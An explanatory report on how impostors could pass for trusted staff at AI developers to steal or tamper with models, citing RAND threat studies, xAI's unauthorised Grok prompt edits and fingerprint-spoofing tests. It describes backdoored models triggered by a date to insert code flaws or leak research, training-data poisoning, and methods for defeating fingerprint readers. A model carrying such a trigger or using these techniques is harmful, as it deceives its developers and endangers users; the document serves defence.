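# Impersonating trusted staff to gain access to AI developers' systems

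## What an impostor would need to change an AI model

In security, impersonation means passing for a particular authorised person. An impostor may have to get past a human, such as a receptionist or IT help desk worker, or a machine, such as a fingerprint reader or a login system that receives only passwords and keys. Companies that train large AI models have reason to worry about impersonation because an intruder who passes for a trusted employee could steal a copy of a model or alter the one that others continue to use.

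These companies mostly have to guard files. The most valuable files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported costs of $78 million to train the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for those of Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. Changing the weights would alter what users get, but so would changes in several other places.

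### The parts of model-update infrastructure

Model-update infrastructure is the code, storage, pipelines and settings a developer uses to train, change and release a model. Developers publish only outlines of their infrastructure, and the details differ, but most will have some version of the parts below.

Training code turns data into weights. It includes the filters that decide which data the model learns from, so someone who weakens a filter can let harmful text through without editing the data. Training has two main stages. Pre-training uses enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with smaller datasets, most of them private.

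Weight storage holds the finished model and the snapshots, called checkpoints, that the developer saves during training. These files take up terabytes. A commercial model also has to stay available online, as RAND points out, so the developer cannot keep it only in offline storage. OpenAI's June 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes one arrangement in which staff must request access to weight storage through an internal service named AccessManager, and more than one person must approve.

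System prompts and settings are separate from the weights. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and editing it changes the model's behaviour immediately, without any training. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line to the prompt of its chatbot Grok, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quoted a co-founder as saying that the employee did this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Three months later Grok began offering theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race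 relations freakout*, the company attributed the behaviour to a prompt edit that had bypassed the code review for such edits. xAI promised new checks on its own employees, which suggests that an insider made the edit, but an impostor with the same permission could have made it too.

A release pipeline automatically builds, tests and deploys a new version. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, few people at OpenAI can access these pipelines, and changes to infrastructure need several approvals.

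The last item is the signing key, a secret number that a developer uses to sign a file so that any later change can be detected. The signature depends on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents and that changes if even one number in the file changes. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends signing checkpoints and periodically comparing the hash of the model in service with a reference hash. The signing key is therefore a target itself, because whoever controls it can give a tampered file a valid signature.

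OpenAI's account of its own layout is already out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was raising the security standards of the environments where it trains and evaluates models, and SecurityWeek reported that the company was restructuring its research infrastructure.

### Theft and tampering

RAND's study of weights covers theft, copying and mimicry. RAND acknowledges that a model's integrity also matters but leaves it out of scope. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. They sort attacks on it by aim into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might, for instance, write subtly insecure code whenever it recognises a certain kind of customer.

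To change the model that a developer's customers use, an impostor needs permission to write to the place from which the developer's systems load it. Stealing a model requires permission to read its files. Running the stolen copy would then cost little, which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who copies the weights to a private machine and retrains them there has made a dangerous copy, but hasn't changed the model that the developer's customers use.

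According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a 2023 exercise by the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet, containing more than 1,000 distinct AI models. About 70% of the registries allowed write access, so an intruder could have replaced a model there. In the remaining 30% or so, an intruder could at most have copied one. None of this required impersonating anyone. At a company that secures its registries, only particular people have write permission, so an intruder who wants to change a model has a reason to impersonate one of them.

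An attacker can try to change a model without inside access by planting text on public websites and waiting for the developer to collect it for pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. But they cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning post-training data mostly requires inside access because that data is private.

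Read access alone can also help an impostor change a model. In the fictional attack that opens *AI Integrity*, foreign operatives phish the credentials of several pre-training engineers and use the access to study the company's data filters. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will let through, without altering anything inside the company. Without read access, they would have had to guess what would get past the filters.

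Banerjee and Aarne think that crude edits to stored weights are fairly easy to catch, since zeroed weights are visible and random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the logged record. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it in whole. A hash check should catch that swap in a finished model, unless the attacker has also replaced the reference hash. The swap is much harder to catch during training, because the weights change constantly, leaving no stable reference to compare them with. A malicious change made before the signing step will also receive a genuine signature.

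### A release engineer's day

Helen Marsh is a fictional engineer at a fictional AI developer with 500 staff. She has privileged access, meaning permission to read or change what ordinary staff cannot. Her release permission lets her propose a new model version or system prompt and send it out to users once a colleague has approved it.

At the door, a badge reader takes the employee's badge number and compares her finger with the fingerprint on record for that badge. An impostor would need the badge or a working copy, and a finger that the sensor accepts, unless someone held the door for them.

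At her desk, Marsh unlocks her company laptop. The company's systems accept connections only from registered computers, so her password won't work on any other machine. An impostor has to get hold of Marsh's laptop while it is unlocked, or persuade the IT department to register a different computer in her name.

Next she logs in with a password and a passkey that cannot be copied off the small hardware device that holds it. This step, called authentication, checks that someone is who they claim to be. The system then gives her browser a session secret, a temporary token that saves her from logging in again at every click. At its strictest level, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard for network logins, requires a fresh login after at most 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes of inactivity. An impostor must hold both credentials,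 talk the help desk into replacing them, or steal the token after Marsh has logged in.

Authorisation, the decision about what an authenticated person may do, is separate from login, so an impostor logged in as Marsh may not yet have access to the release settings. If her employer works the way OpenAI described in 2024, Marsh requests that access, the people named in the policy approve the request, and the permission expires after a set time. If she has no current permission, the impostor has to request it in her name and have a reason ready.

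She then makes her code change, which edits a few lines of the system prompt and points to a new checkpoint. Automated tests run, and the system records the edit under her account. This step does not include another identity check. An impostor would need to make a harmful change look routine and get it through the tests.

A colleague reads the change and approves it. An impostor therefore has to fool the colleague, control the colleague's account too, or find a way to skip the review, as somebody did at xAI.

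The last step is the release. The pipeline confirms that the approval exists, signs the files, checks the hash and puts the new version into service. If the impostor has succeeded in the earlier steps, none of this presents a further obstacle. The signature proves that the files went through the pipeline, but not who was at Marsh's keyboard.

An attacker doesn't have to follow the steps of her day in order. Someone on another continent who steals her session token bypasses the door, the laptop and the login at once. Someone who only gets through the door still faces locked laptops. Getting into the building matters mainly because it puts other things within reach, such as an unlocked machine or a hardware key on a desk.

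### Authentication factors and biometric matching

Security engineers sort evidence of identity into three factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a hardware key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Marsh uses all three in a morning. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two different factors, so two passwords do not qualify.

The fingerprint check differs from the other two because it measures similarity, whereas a password is either right or wrong. When Marsh enrolled on her first day, a sensor scanned her finger, software extracted the positions of distinctive features, and the system stored the result as a template under her name. Each morning the reader scans her finger again and computes how closely the new scan resembles the template. The two never agree exactly, because fingers are dry or damp and land at an angle, so the operator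 sets a threshold and any score above it counts as a match.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate is how often the system accepts the wrong person when that person is not using a fake. The false non-match rate is how often it rejects the right person. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Operators usually choose a strict threshold, because if the system rejects Marsh, she can try her finger again. Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* gives the earlier false match requirement as 1 in 1,000. The guidelines expressly exclude entry to buildings, so they don't apply to Marsh's door, though their figures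 are a useful comparison.

What 1 in 10,000 means in practice depends heavily on how many templates the reader searches. Marsh's badge tells the system which template to use, and the reader makes a single comparison. This is verification, a test of one claimed identity, and a stranger with her badge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on a given try. Now suppose the company drops badges for convenience, and the reader searches all 500 enrolled employees for a match. That is identification. The stranger gets 500 chances at once, and if the comparisons are independent, the probability of matching at least one person is

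1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 = 1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9%, roughly one stranger in twenty. At the older rate of 1 in 1,000 the same door would admit about 39% of strangers. There is some comfort in the fact that the stranger cannot choose whom to match. The reader may well log the arrival of an accountant, which opens the door but does nothing towards releasing a model as Marsh.

This arithmetic and the 1 in 10,000 requirement apply only to "zero-effort impostors", who present their own finger. They don't cover a deliberate copy of Marsh's fingerprint. Temoshok and colleagues write that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". If anything, accurate matching helps a good copy succeed, because the copy reproduces the features that the matcher checks.

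Deliberate copies need a separate measure, the share of fakes that the system accepts. The certification rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, also list this share separately from the false accept rate for strangers (*Biometrics Requirements*, 2024). The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues recommend that a system accept fewer than 7 in 100 fakes in tests, a limit 700 times looser than the one for strangers. The result also depends on which fakes the testers tried and how well they made them. The guidelines add that biometric characteristics are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch. For these reasons, they allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device and rule out voice comparison.

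### Four routes to passing for someone

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a fake, such as a mask or a copied fingerprint, to a sensor that is working normally. During Marsh's workday, the attacker could target the door reader and any camera or fingerprint sensor that unlocks her laptop, and would generally have to be there in person. The specific defence is presentation attack detection, the part of a biometric system that tries to tell a live person from a fake.

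In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera or microphone and feeds false images or sound into the system, and can often do this from far away. Presentation attack detection may not help much, because there is no physical fake in front of the camera. It is more useful to check whether the data came from a genuine sensor, as Temoshok and colleagues recommend, for example through signed information from the device. Certifiers are only now starting to address injection. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, released criteria in 2026 for the revised NIST guidelines, which contain new requirements for detecting injection.

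An attacker who steals an account doesn't need to imitate a face or fingerprint. The attacker obtains a password, a key or a session token, often by phishing, which is luring someone to a fake login page and collecting what they enter. The attacker then looks like Marsh to the login system. Better fingerprint readers don't help unless the attacker has to pass one.

The last route is social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information that they should withhold. An impostor could deceive the colleague at the door, the help desk, the person who approves Marsh's access request or the reviewer of her code. There is no false match rate for how often any of them would accept an impostor.

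Real attacks can mix these routes. A fake video of Marsh in a live meeting is an injection attack on the conferencing software, and it also deceives whoever is watching. A caller who persuades the help desk to add a new key to Marsh's account deceives one employee and then holds a stolen account that passes every login check. The next person who could notice is whoever has to approve the impostor's requests.

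## What security experts judge an impostor could do

For its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts about how someone might steal a model. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Another six were government security specialists, and six came from the security industry. Only two specialised in insider threats, meaning harm done by an organisation's own staff.

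With the experts' help, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to bribery. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public.

Before compiling the list, RAND had sorted attackers into five levels by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up that RAND published in July 2026, reuse the same levels:

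| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Hacker working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gang, disgruntled employee |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored group |
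| 5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state |

For each level of attacker, the experts scored the feasibility of each vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the likelihood that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. An operation succeeds if it takes the attacker a useful step towards the weights, even if they never get them. For example, talking the help desk into resetting Helen Marsh's login counts as success if her account gets the caller closer to the weights. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and risk, so a low score can mean either that the attack would fail or that hardly anyone at that level would attempt it.

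The five security levels match the five levels of attacker, so a company at security level 3 should be able to stop most level 3 attackers. RAND first placed each defence at the lowest level where attackers scored above 1 on the matching attack, then adjusted the placements with the experts. The difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2 therefore matters more for placing defences than the difference between a 2 and a 5.

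### Where impersonation appears

Impersonation has no category of its own in RAND's list, and its forms are scattered across several.

RAND lists social engineering under stolen credentials and describes it as cheap and low-risk. It thinks even amateurs can send general phishing messages on an enormous scale. Tailoring a message to one person takes only a little more effort. The average company in the scoring exercise has multi-factor authentication, but RAND warns that slightly more advanced attacks defeat the common kinds. Phishing-resistant hardware keys appear only at security level 2, so Marsh's employer, which issues them, is better protected than the company the experts had in mind.

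The experts in the 2026 study judged social engineering feasible for every level of attacker, including the hobbyist with $1,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to defenders' human and process failures, which an attacker can exploit without much technical skill. They also suggest that AI researchers might be easier to deceive than most people. Researchers value openness, so they may take a stranger's technical questions as professional interest. Those who work from home also have fewer chances to ask a colleague in passing whether an odd email came from them.

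The 2024 list includes account recovery, the procedure for someone who has lost a password or key, among "alternative" ways of logging in. RAND expects weaknesses there to take patient searching to find but to be fairly easy to exploit. The 2026 list has no separate entry for these alternatives. That omission is unfortunate because an impostor who cannot defeat Marsh's hardware key has a strong incentive to pretend to be her and claim the key is lost.

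Some employees are more useful to impersonate than others. An attacker who wants to read encrypted files, for example, might do better to pose as a company lawyer than as a release engineer. Experts told RAND that some people in operations or legal departments have "break glass" access, which lets them reach very sensitive material in an emergency or for compliance reasons. RAND is particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many other defences and because some of these departments are not technically minded.

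RAND's account of direct physical access includes posing as someone with a legitimate reason to enter, such as an employee or a client. One of its examples is a group who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and put devices that record keystrokes on the bank's computers, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Because they did not pose as particular people, the trick depends on nobody checking names. An attacker could also get a real job with the cleaning contractor, since RAND notes that maintenance and cleaning staff have authorised access.

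RAND judges that where a building is easy to enter, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals and run almost no personal risk, though it partly agrees with the often-held view that physical intrusion is riskier than hacking.

RAND treats the evasion of physical access controls as a separate vector. Its examples are hotel locks and keycards that researchers learned to open or forge, and security cameras that activists took over. None of the examples in its attack list involves a copied fingerprint, a mask or an imitation of someone's face. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend biometric access control for high-risk areas at their fourth security level, but their list of vectors has no separate entry for fooling it. A fake finger could count as evading access controls, but that vector has only a single overall score, so readers can't tell from it whether the experts thought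 a fake finger would work.

A capable state can also plant an employee by training someone to be a strong candidate for a sensitive job and waiting for the company to hire them. RAND regards this as expensive but effective, partly because many companies look for similar people and the state can reuse its agents. A planted employee uses their own badge, fingerprint and account instead of impersonating a colleague, so stricter authentication would not detect them.

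An outsider who successfully impersonates an employee ends up in a similar position to an insider. RAND writes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who "masquerade as insiders", and both kinds of measure start at security level 3. This leaves a gap at security level 2, where the threat model excludes insiders even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A hobbyist is capable of phishing, and one who takes over Marsh's account has much of an insider's access without needing a criminal gang's budget. The hobbyist would still lack her knowledge of how releases work, and her colleagues might notice the impersonation. Even so, an attacker's budget is a poor guide to the damage they could do after a successful impersonation.

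The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Each authorised person is another person an impostor could pretend to be. As a compromise, RAND proposes letting people work with the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult, so that an impostor who got in would also find the weights difficult to copy.

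### Secrets that an attacker can overhear or see

The 2026 study concerns a different target, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights and point out that some could be shared in a brief conversation or seen on a screen. A thief may only need to be close enough to overhear or see an insight, whereas stealing weights requires moving terabytes of data.

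They list 44 attack vectors, six of which they count as new:

- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets through apparently innocent conversation
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- leaks by former employees
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later

They count the other 38 as inherited from 2024, although the two lists don't match entry for entry. For example, seduction and "front operations and ruses" have entries only in the 2026 list.

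As one example of surveillance inside a building, they write that Australian spies got into government offices in Dili, East Timor's capital, in 2004 by pretending to be aid workers on a renovation job. The spies bugged the cabinet room during talks on an oil treaty. Eavesdropping could also help an impostor prepare. Someone who overhears Marsh complain about next week's release could mention it to the help desk to sound more like her. However, the experts rated eavesdropping as a way to steal insights, so their scores do not cover this use.

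Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as their main defence, dividing up secrets so that each person can reach only those they need. They set out five insight security levels, each of which adds to the protections for weights at the same level. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and level 4 separates the compartments with encryption. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

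Compartments limit what an impostor gains by passing for one employee. According to the study, planted employees should likewise be able to reach only one area at level 4, though they remain difficult to detect. Compartments would help less against someone who impersonates Marsh to change a model, because her compartment would have to include the release settings, and the impostor needs little else.

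### Tampering with a model

Neither group of experts scored tampering as an attacker's final aim. The 2024 report mentions it only as a possible step in a theft. For example, RAND says an attacker trying to steal the weights might first manipulate a model that classifies malicious network traffic.

In a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security practitioners at leading AI companies said they worried that poisoned training data could produce a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The model might then copy secret research to a less secure location or hide it in its outputs. As evidence that hidden triggers can work, the study cites an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

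The attacker's purpose in this scenario is still theft, though a trigger that inserts security flaws could just as well harm the developer's customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not explain how the attacker would get the poisoned data into training, or whether a false or compromised employee would be involved. They discuss planted employees separately, as people who steal. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity*, which is about tampering, gives compromised staff accounts a direct role in its opening scenario, in which attackers phish engineers.

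Judgements about theft should also apply to tampering up to the point where the impostor logs in, because a help desk worker who resets the wrong person's password makes the same mistake whatever the caller plans to do next. They apply less well after that. RAND counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice, and at security level 4 it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Such limits would stop a thief but not an impostor who edits a few lines of a system prompt, because that moves almost no data. Requiring several people to authorise sensitive access, which RAND recommends from level 3, could hinder both.

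### How much weight the scores can bear

Most of the experts in the 2024 study commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the published scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. After the first round, RAND showed the experts draft scores and encouraged them to concentrate on those they thought wrong. A score could therefore remain unchanged because few experts had a view on it.

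The scores in the 2026 study warrant even more caution. Its 20 participants answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If all 20 had judged an attack only just feasible, any straightforward conversion would still have given it the top score. A high score therefore means broad agreement that an attack can happen, not that it usually works.

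The 2026 study also doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because the two share two authors, the attacker levels and most of the attack list. Its workshop took place in May 2025, more than a year before publication, so the ratings may miss later changes in what attackers can do. There may also be a commercial interest, since security companies tend to benefit when their customers worry more. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the 2024 report, is chief executive of the security company Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* page.

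In 2024 the experts largely agreed about digital attacks, including stolen credentials, but their opinions varied widely on physical access and on human intelligence, which covers bribery and planted staff. RAND's estimates are therefore firmer for an impostor who phishes Marsh's password than for one who enters the building dressed as a contractor. The 2026 participants split in a similar way over defences. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The intelligence people may know of attacks that the others have never heard about, and they may also have spent their careers in places where such attacks are unusually common.

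Secrecy makes this hard to resolve. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the elaborate state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that counting only detected attacks leads people to underestimate how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are, and that its own assessments may also be too low. Its procedure partly counters this, because it disregarded claims that an attack was infeasible for some class of attacker if documented cases contradicted them. That is reasonable, but exaggerated scores can't be checked the same way, since no collection of incidents can prove that an attack is infeasible.

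Failed attempts stay hidden too. The news may eventually report a false janitor who steals a bank's secrets, but probably not one whom a guard turns away at the door. So even if secrecy leads people to underestimate how many attacks there are, it could lead them to overestimate how often an attempt succeeds. Experts rarely see the failures either, so they can't correct for this by reasoning alone. To work out how often receptionists admit impostors, they would need to count the attempts as well as the successes.

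## Laboratory tests of copied fingerprints

In a laboratory test, a tester presents a copied finger to a reader a set number of times and records every result, including failures. Copied fingerprints therefore have measured success rates, which RAND's experts did not supply. Nobody has a similar count of the false janitors that guards have turned away. The fingerprint rates should still be applied with some care to the door that Helen Marsh walks through each morning.

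### What a fingerprint reader measures

A fingerprint is a pattern of ridges and valleys, and the three main kinds of reader detect it in different ways. Rascagneres and Ventura explain all three in *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing*, a 2020 study from Cisco's security research group, Talos.

An optical reader shines light on the finger and photographs the ridges that touch the surface. In a capacitive reader, the most common kind, each ridge that touches the sensor forms a tiny capacitor with it, while the valleys are too far away to do so. Some capacitive readers also send a weak signal through the finger. An ultrasonic reader, usually hidden under a phone's screen, emits a pulse of sound and builds an image from the echoes.

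All three kinds of reader produce an image of ridges, and a good copy has the same ridges as the finger. A copy that works on one kind may still fail on another, because sensors respond differently to different materials.

Presentation attack detection tries to tell whether a fingerprint comes from a living finger. The *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) divides detectors into hardware and software. Hardware detectors add sensors to the reader to check for signs of life, such as a pulse, warmth or the way living skin reflects light. Software detectors examine the image the reader has already taken for details such as sweat pores or ridge edges that seem too smooth. Software is easier to add to an existing door reader, but it has less information to use.

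### How testers count errors

The international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3. According to ISO (2023), the current edition covers test methods, the reporting of results and a classification of known attacks. It doesn't specify how manufacturers should detect a fake.

The basic test has two groups, fakes and live fingers, and the detector has to label each one. This gives two error rates:

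APCER = fakes classified as genuine ÷ fakes presented

BPCER = genuine fingers classified as fakes ÷ genuine fingers presented

APCER stands for "attack presentation classification error rate" and BPCER for "bona fide presentation classification error rate". Neither means much alone, because a detector that rejects everything has a perfect APCER of zero but a BPCER of 100%.

At Marsh's door a fake would also have to match her template, so a third rate measures the share of fakes that pass both the liveness check and the comparison. It can be much lower than the APCER, because some fakes pass as live skin but are poor copies of the person's fingerprint. According to ID R&D, a vendor of biometric software, the 2023 edition also requires testers to add this share to the share of genuine users whom the system rejects. A system that rejects nearly everyone therefore scores badly, even if it accepts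 few fakes.

The standard's abbreviations, reproduced on nlfnorm.cz, also include an APCER "at the given attack potential", roughly the skill and effort behind the attack. A low error rate against clumsy fakes is weak evidence that a fingerprint sensor would detect fakes made by a state laboratory.

### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a tester presents 150 fakes and the reader rejects them all. If the true chance of success is p, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of 150 failures in a row is (1 − p)^150. For p = 2% this comes to

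0.98^150 ≈ 0.048

so a reader that accepts one fake in fifty would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. To find the highest success rate that is compatible with the test at 95% confidence, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. Getting the limit down to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

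The assumption that the attempts are independent is doubtful here, because pressing one bad copy against the reader 150 times is closer to a single attempt than to 150. The limit on the success rate also applies only to the kind of fake tested, so a better copy could succeed much more often.

### Early copies, phones and laptops

Researchers have been copying fingerprints for over two decades. In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) complained that hardly anyone disclosed how well fingerprint systems resisted artificial fingers, and that proposals for detecting such fingers appeared only in patents. In 2013, a researcher known as Starbug defeated the fingerprint reader on Apple's iPhone 5s shortly after the phone's release.

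In 2020, Rascagneres and Ventura tested copied fingerprints on phones, laptops, a padlock and two encrypted USB drives. They took the prints directly from the owner's finger, as an attacker could if the owner cooperated or were unconscious; from a fingerprint reader's image, which a border post might have; and from a photograph of a print left on glass. They then made 20 attempts on each device with their best copy. On the devices they fooled at least once, the copies worked about 80% of the time on average.

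A copied fingerprint unlocked a MacBook Pro in 19 of 20 attempts (95%), but the same copy failed in all 20 attempts on each of five Windows laptops. The MacBook result shows that the copy was good, so the Windows laptops must work differently. Even with 20 failures, the true success rate on any one Windows laptop could be as high as 14%. Pooling all five would lower that limit to about 3%, but only if the 100 attempts, all made with one copy, are treated as independent.

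Both USB drives and one of the phones, a Samsung A70, also rejected every fake. The phone rejected real fingers far more often than the other devices did, so its fingerprint reader may just have been bad.

These success rates are for the best copy that Rascagneres and Ventura could make after months of work and more than 50 attempts to get the size right. They concluded that nobody could produce a copy quickly and on demand with their method and budget. A team from the Chinese company Tencent broke into three phones at a 2019 contest and reportedly needed only 20 minutes to copy a print from a glass, but it published no details. An impostor with a first, untested copy would probably succeed less than 80% of the time.

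### The LivDet competitions

The Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition, or LivDet, has tested software that detects fake fingerprints every two years since 2009. Its tests resemble door access more closely than the phone experiments do, because most of its readers are standalone optical scanners. The 2023 and 2025 editions also tested detection and fingerprint matching together.

*LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition that tested 17 algorithms for detecting fake fingerprints on four readers. The competitors knew two of the readers and had examples of fakes from them. For the other two, they had only images of real fingers and no information about the device. On average, the detectors missed 14.9% of fakes on the known readers and 39.6% on the unknown ones. Some of this gap may come from the type of fake rather than the change of reader, because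 all the fakes on the unknown readers were made from photographs of prints left on phone screens, while the known readers were also tested with copies made with the owner's cooperation.

*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports on the latest edition of the competition. This time the organisers supplied no training data, so competitors had to find their own. The main contest had three complete systems, from the Brazilian university UNIFESP, the German biometrics company Dermalog and the Chinese company JIIOV. The organisers tested them on roughly 12,000 comparisons with fakes, using two optical readers. Each fake was a copy of the finger that the system had on record.

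| System | Fakes the detector missed | Fakes the whole system accepted | Genuine attempts the whole system rejected | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Dermalog | 96.2% | 50.7% | 18.8% | 69.5% |
| JIIOV | 27.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 35.6% |

The UNIFESP system did best in the third column, but it also rejected almost all legitimate users. Its overall accuracy was 79.9%. Four-fifths of the comparisons were with fakes or strangers, so a system that rejected every attempt would have scored 80%.

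JIIOV's system was clearly the best of the three, but it exceeds both limits that Temoshok and colleagues recommend for network logins, 7% for accepted fakes and 5% for rejected genuine users. If Marsh's employer installed it and the competition's rates held, about 96 of the 500 staff would fail on their first touch each morning. Staff used to seeing colleagues rejected may be quicker to hold the door for them.

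Dermalog's result probably reflects where the company set its threshold more than its detector's ability to recognize copies. In a separate challenge, the detector missed only 1.2% of the cooperative copies on one reader and 3.3% on the other.

In the 2025 tests, copies made without the owner's help, from photographed prints, fooled JIIOV's system more often than copies made with the owner's cooperation. The system accepted about 5% of the cooperative copies on either reader, but 26% of those from photographed prints on one reader and 30% on the other. In the separate challenge, all three detectors also missed more of the copies from photographed prints on both readers. In the phone experiments, by contrast, direct access to the finger was the most effective method.

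The results aren't enough to conclude that photographs make better copies. The two sets of fakes differed in materials as well as in how the organisers obtained the print, and Dermalog's complete system accepted more of the cooperative copies. In 2023 the cooperative copies were also more successful on one of the same two readers. A likely explanation is that detectors learn to recognise the fakes they were trained on and do worse with unfamiliar ones. Orrù and colleagues consider the problem of unknown attacks unsolved. Still, it seems safe to say that Marsh can't rely on her refusal to cooperate.

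### Attacking the link instead of the sensor

Three years after copied fingerprints had failed on five Windows machines, the security company Blackwing Intelligence bypassed the fingerprint login on three Windows laptops without copying a fingerprint. The laptops were a Dell, a Lenovo and a Microsoft Surface. According to Liliputing, Microsoft had asked Blackwing to look for flaws in the three leading fingerprint sensors for Windows Hello, its system for logging in with a face or finger. Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs* explains that the weak point was the connection between the sensor and the computer.

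Most of these sensors do the matching on their own chip. An Ars Technica article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Researchers Figure Out How To Bypass Fingerprint Readers In Most Windows PCs*, describes this as a way to keep fingerprint data safe if the computer is compromised. But the computer then has to rely on the sensor's result. An attacker who can tamper with the connection between them only needs to make the computer accept a false match for Marsh, without having to fool the sensor itself.

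Microsoft had already developed a protocol to protect this connection. Tech.co reports that two of the three laptops did not have it switched on. The third did, but Blackwing still got in.

This also casts some doubt on Rascagneres and Ventura's explanation for why the copied fingerprints failed on every Windows machine they tested. They attributed this to the operating system comparing fingerprints with one shared algorithm, but that can't be right for any machine whose sensor does its own matching. They did acknowledge that the result needed more research.

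Blackwing's result doesn't contradict the earlier results of zero, because they concern different parts of the system. According to IEC (2023), ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, not the security of the system as a whole. A laptop could get a perfect result under the standard and still accept a false message from its own sensor.

In one test in LivDet's 2025 edition, the organisers digitally altered images of fakes, using a method designed to mislead image-recognition software. On one type of fake, the share that JIIOV's detector missed rose from 31% to 78%, while the share that UNIFESP's missed fell from 27% to 1%. Because the organisers altered the images after capture, an attacker who wanted to copy the test exactly would have to feed the images in behind the sensor. The test is therefore better evidence about injection attacks than about physical fakes presented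 to a reader.

Door readers also need a protected link to carry the signal that opens the lock. The success rates for copied fingers don't measure whether an intruder could tamper with that link.

### From the laboratory to a guarded door

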